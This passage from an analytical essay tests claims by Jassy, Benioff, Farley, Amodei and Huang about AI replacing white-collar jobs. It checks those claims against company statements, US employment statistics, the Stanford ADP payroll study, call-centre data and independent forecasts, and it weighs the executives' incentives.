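Cuts that Amazon doesn't attribute to AI therefore make it likely that its corporate workforce is getting smaller, as Jassy's memo expected, but they don't support his claim about why. In her October 2025 message, Galetti wrote that in 2026 the company would look for more "efficiency gains", "as Andy talked about earlier this year", which sounds like a reference to the memo. But she attributed the January cuts to teams that had not finished reorganising in October, and CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* noted that Amazon's leaders did not discuss AI's effect on either layoff decision.

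Amazon's explanation had barely changed by the end of 2026. A spokesman told KIRO 7 that the December cuts resulted from a review of team structures, meant to make sure the company was "set up to move fast". EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) noted that Amazon had not said AI directly caused them. The "few years" in Jassy's prediction have not passed, and "not right now" left room for later cuts that he would attribute to AI. The memo's prediction could also come true without layoffs if Amazon stopped replacing people who leave. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this unless Amazon resumed publishing its corporate headcount.

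### Benioff's figure of 30% to 50%

Benioff told Bloomberg in a June 2025 interview that AI was already doing 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce, citing software engineering and customer service as examples. Salesforce sells AI agents to other businesses under the name Agentforce, so a high figure also helps promote its products.

Salesforce published no method for the estimate, and "the work" could mean several things. Benioff may have meant the share of tasks that AI completes, which in customer support might be the proportion of enquiries that an AI agent answers without human help. But AI agents tend to get the easy enquiries first, so one that answers half of all enquiries could save much less than half of the staff's time.

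He may instead have meant a productivity gain. If programmers produce 30% more with AI, each unit of output takes 23% less human work, not 30% less, because 1 divided by 1.3 is about 0.77. With a 50% gain, it takes 33% less.

The range may instead apply only to the functions Benioff mentioned. If those functions employed a third of Salesforce's staff, and AI did 30% to 50% of the work there and none elsewhere, it would do between 10% and 17% of the whole company's work.

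Some of what AI does may also be work that nobody did before. Benioff has said that Salesforce failed to return more than 100 million calls from potential customers over 26 years because it had too few people, and that AI agents now follow up such enquiries. If staff do 100 units of work and agents add another 50, AI does a third of the total even though the staff's workload hasn't fallen.

If Benioff's figure meant that AI had taken over 30% to 50% of the existing work across the company, Salesforce's output would have to grow by 43% to 100% to keep employment constant. Its revenue grew by about 9% in the year to January 2025. With growth of 9% and an AI share of 30%, the company would need about 24% fewer people, a reduction of about 18,000 from the 76,453 it employed in January 2025. The best-known staff reduction at Salesforce, in customer support, was less than a quarter of that size.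 Benioff was more likely describing particular functions, or counting tasks in a way that doesn't translate into jobs.

### Staffing at Salesforce

In July 2025, a few weeks after giving the 30% to 50% figure, Benioff said he did not expect AI agents to cause mass unemployment. He saw AI mainly as a way to help people do their jobs. The two statements are compatible, since a share of work isn't a share of jobs. His view is closer to Huang's than to Farley's or Amodei's.

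Around the start of September, Benioff said on a podcast that Salesforce had gone from about 9,000 people in customer support to about 5,000 because it needed fewer of them. Unlike Jassy, he attributed the reduction to AI. The 44% fall happens to lie within the range he gave for AI's share of the work.

This is the clearest case of replacement that any of the five men has described at his own company, but it doesn't mean 4,000 people lost their jobs. Salesforce said that its AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to fill many vacancies in the department, and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other work, including sales and professional services. Those transfers account for only part of the 4,000. The company did not say how many of the others left by choice, how many it dismissed, or whether contractors took over any of the work.

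In December 2024 Benioff also announced plans to hire 2,000 people to sell Salesforce's AI products, half as many as its support department later lost. Huang could fairly cite this as an example of AI creating jobs, but Salesforce needs those salespeople because it sells AI. Its customers, who buy agents partly to save on staff, have no similar reason to hire.

Benioff said in 2026 that Salesforce would hire no more engineers, after saying much the same about 2025. He could have meant that the engineering staff would stop growing, or that the company would not replace engineers who left, which would shrink the staff every year. Either way, the effect would fall first on people looking for entry-level jobs, the group in Amodei's forecast, who are not counted in layoff figures.

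Salesforce also laid off staff in 2026, and its filings on those cuts do not mention AI. This is weak evidence that AI played no part, because federal law requires employers to give notice of mass layoffs but not to give a reason. Still, it leaves almost all the evidence linking AI to job losses at Salesforce coming from what Benioff and the company have said about the support department.

Salesforce's annual reports neither confirm nor refute Benioff's claim about support jobs. The company had 79,390 employees in January 2023, 72,682 a year later and 76,453 in January 2025. The fall came after Salesforce cut about 10% of its staff, well before Agentforce existed. Benioff blamed that cut on too much hiring during the pandemic, and the company was growing again by the time he made his claim. In November 2025 it bought Informatica, a data management company with thousands of employees, so later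 totals mix the effects of AI with those of the purchase. Even without the purchase, the loss of 4,000 support jobs would be hard to detect in a company-wide total, because it is only about 5% of the workforce. Checking the claim would require Salesforce to publish the number of support staff and contractors alongside the number of cases they handle.

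## What employment data and independent forecasts show

Jassy and Benioff spoke about single companies, so national statistics can be used to test only the claims by Farley, Amodei and Huang. If AI were replacing half of all white-collar workers, as Farley said, white-collar employment would fall while other employment held up. If Amodei were right about entry-level jobs, employers would be hiring fewer young people into AI-exposed jobs, where AI can do or already does a large share of the tasks. His forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment would also require experienced people to lose work, so unemployment would rise faster among workers in exposed jobs than among other workers. If Huang were right, employment in exposed jobs would hold steady or grow.

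A recession could also raise unemployment and reduce hiring, so comparing workers more exposed to AI with those less exposed is more informative than comparing one year with the next.

### Unemployment and white-collar jobs in late 2026

US unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among graduates aged 25 and over, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. Neither figure suggests that mass unemployment among office workers has begun.

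But the number of people with jobs fell slightly over the year, from 163.8 million to 163.6 million. Unemployment went down because the labour force shrank by about a million. If the share of adults working or looking for work had stayed at its November 2025 level, and the number of jobs had been no higher, the rate would have been about 5.0%. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes the economist Bill Adams, who says that an ageing workforce and lower immigration mean the country needs fewer new jobs to maintain full employment. Employers could therefore cut white-collar hiring considerably before it showed in the unemployment rate.

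Some white-collar industries have gained jobs and others have lost them. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) puts employment in professional and business services, which include law, accounting and engineering firms, at 22.59 million, up 197,000 in the year to November. The information industries, such as software publishing and broadcasting, lost 109,000 jobs, and finance lost 103,000. Together the three groups lost about 15,000 of their 34.4 million jobs, or less than 0.1%. These categories match white-collar work only roughly, since a hospital's accountant counts under health care and an office cleaner may count under business services.

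A longer comparison looks worse for office workers. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. It found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to roughly 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. (This definition of white-collar work is much narrower than the 71 million managers and professionals in the official count.)

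That pattern fits Farley's forecast, but the fall is only about 2%. At the same pace, it would take around 80 years to lose half of these jobs. The researchers also estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. They think most of the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place" rather than losing jobs.

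Hiring may have improved since then. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) reported that professional and business services gained about 70,000 jobs in October, which the economist Andrew Flowers called a "real reversal". But one month is weak evidence, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has already cut its estimate of October's total job growth from 165,000 to 144,000.

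### McCrory's comparison of exposed and less exposed workers

In a July 2026 essay, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, tested Amodei's unemployment forecast more directly. He identified jobs with a large share of tasks that people use Claude to automate, and found that unemployment among those workers had not worsened relative to workers in less exposed jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

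McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any job in the Labor Department's database of occupations. People with more expertise also get better results from the model and recover better when it makes a mistake. If McCrory is right, AI is currently making skilled workers more productive, which is closer to Huang's account than to Amodei's.

However, the comparison groups unemployed people by their previous occupation, so it leaves out graduates who haven't found a first job. McCrory's result is therefore better evidence that AI isn't displacing established workers than that it isn't closing off entry-level jobs.

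McCrory did see softer hiring of young people in exposed jobs. In an earlier paper, *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory estimated a relative fall of 14% in such hiring. The result was barely statistically significant, and they noted that some of the young people might have stayed in their existing jobs or changed careers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese account of the July essay, McCrory also said that the US labour market had cooled more since 2022 than in any previous period without a recession. Employers were hiring little and dismissing few people, which first hurts people starting their careers, with or without AI.

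### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then tracked employment in each group by age.

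Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three less exposed groups it grew about 10%. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81), which is the study's headline figure. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

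Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so the study does not support the idea that AI is already replacing white-collar workers in general.

The gap among young workers came from weaker hiring. Those in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. This fits the first stages of replacement that Amodei described, in which employers leave positions unfilled. If the gap kept widening at the past year's pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, the end of his range. That would be a very large change, but still less than half.

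The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 is one rival explanation, because it may have hurt industries that employ many young office workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for other differences. The ranges below are based on the study's standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Approximate 95% range |
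|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after they peaked. Education is the serious problem, because comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the remainder could be chance. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The data can't yet distinguish these two possibilities.

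Overhiring by technology companies can't fully explain the gap, which remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations. A related objection is that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues and Iscenko and Curto Millet also found. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the exposed jobs had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to less exposed jobs, and then fell below it.

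The most suggestive evidence that AI is a cause comes from comparing employment with records of how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. Neither interest rates nor overhiring would obviously produce that difference.

Still, the economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average employer, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the calculation. Earlier versions of the study led with those estimates.

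Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for these impacts in national survey data from June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

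This is compatible with the Stanford finding, because a graduate who works in a shop after failing to become an analyst still counts as employed. But it suggests that most of the young people missing from exposed jobs have found other work or continued studying. Still, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put recent graduates' unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026, more than twice the November rate for graduates aged 25 and over.

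### Call centres and the other jobs Farley named

In September 2026 Farley named call-centre work, spreadsheet work in finance and entry-level programming as jobs that AI would change and eliminate. His claim about call centres is the easiest to check. In October 2026 Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, published *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which found global employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year fall.

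The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots, and so does a comparison within middle-income countries. Call-centre employment there moved in line with other office work before ChatGPT, then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. Still, a loss of about one job in twenty in nearly three years is far from elimination.

Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official figures showing that the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the latest count. It also puts annual staff turnover at 30% to 45%. At 30%, a call centre that stopped hiring would lose half its staff in two years without dismissing anyone, so the decline could speed up quickly if employers came to trust AI.

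Some American call-centre jobs have moved abroad rather than being replaced by AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported strong growth in overseas call centres. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) found that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, was still expanding. That industry also includes IT and back-office work, so it can grow while call centres worldwide shrink. Its growth still shows that cheap human labour remains competitive with AI for many customers.

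The evidence on Farley's other two groups is more limited. Employment in finance has fallen by 129,000, or 1.4%, since May 2025. Wolf Street attributes some of the industry's troubles to the collapse in mortgage lending after 2022, and the total includes bank tellers as well as people who work on spreadsheets. McCrory found that advertisements for software engineering jobs had risen more than the average for all jobs since May 2025. That supports Huang's optimism about engineers, but the advertisements include senior jobs, so they are weak evidence about beginners.

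### Forecasters who do not run companies

The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, about AI. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are hard to compare with the executives' claims because they don't estimate how many jobs will disappear. For example, a panel could expect AI to outperform the best professionals in every office occupation, but only in 2050, without estimating how many of those jobs would be lost.

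That date would count more heavily against Amodei's view that AI will be capable of most jobs within a few years than against his prediction about jobs. A firm can stop hiring trainees once AI matches a trainee, long before AI beats the best lawyers, so half of entry-level jobs could disappear by 2030 even if the panel is right. AI could also reach the milestone while many people kept their jobs, because clients preferred human workers or the law required them.

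It would be even less relevant to Farley's claim, because he gave no date. If white-collar employment halved by 2060, that would be consistent with both his statement and the panel's forecast.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts employment itself, so its forecasts are closer to the executives' subject. Lichtenberg reports that the bureau expects slower growth through 2034 for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support representatives. These jobs are among those that worry Farley, but the bureau's outlook is much milder than his.

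### What an executive's statement is worth

A chief executive may know things that won't appear in employment statistics for a year, such as a decision to stop recruiting graduates. But what he says is good evidence only if he would be less likely to say it if it were false. If Benioff would have quoted an impressive percentage whether AI was doing a tenth of Salesforce's work or half of it, outsiders can learn very little from the percentage.

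*The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) gives reasons to be suspicious of chief executives' figures for how much work AI does. Such figures suggest to investors that savings are coming and to customers that they should buy more AI. Salesforce, Google and Microsoft all declined to explain how they calculated theirs. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated over 30% of the company's new code, but he estimated that engineers had become only about 10% more productive. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, can count support cases and support staff, so he is in a good position to know how many people that department needs, but he also sells the AI agents he was praising.

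Of the five, Jassy knows the most about what he predicted, because he helps decide how many office workers Amazon employs. His forecast of a smaller workforce therefore deserves more weight than his explanation for it, since Amazon sells AI services and investors may prefer to hear that layoffs reflect progress rather than earlier overhiring. Jassy denied that AI played a role in the October 2025 cuts, but that denial also suited Amazon. Axios put ordinary layoffs in the United States at around 1.5 million a month, so even Amazon's 30,000 job cuts equal only about 2% of one month's total.

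Amodei sees Anthropic's models before the public does and has data on how customers use them. That makes him well informed about what AI can do, but not about how much legal work clients will buy when it gets cheaper. His warning that AI could replace half of junior office workers also advertises Anthropic's models as powerful. But it invites regulation and public hostility, and he proposed a tax that his own company would pay. This is a reason to think he is sincere, although his forecast could still be wrong.

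Huang's interests are just as strong, because Nvidia sells the chips and fear of mass unemployment could lead governments to slow the building of data centres. He knows how much computing power his customers are ordering, but not how many people they will need once it is running. Farley doesn't sell AI, but his campaign for the trades suits Ford. He has first-hand knowledge of Ford's factories but not of the country's law firms and insurers.

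Executives with good inside knowledge can still be wrong about how AI will affect jobs. Goldman recalls that Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the payments company Klarna, promoted AI's ability to replace workers and froze hiring, then reversed the freeze in May 2025 so that customers could always reach a person. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no such jump that summer.

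None of this makes the executives' claims false. Amodei and Huang both earn more when companies buy more AI, yet they disagree, so their interests can't settle which of them is right. The same applies to researchers such as McCrory, who works for Anthropic. *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that his team tries to weigh the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests. His finding about unemployment is reassuring for a company that sells AI, but it contradicts his own chief executive's public warnings. More importantly, it relies partly on government data that economists with no stake in Anthropic can check.
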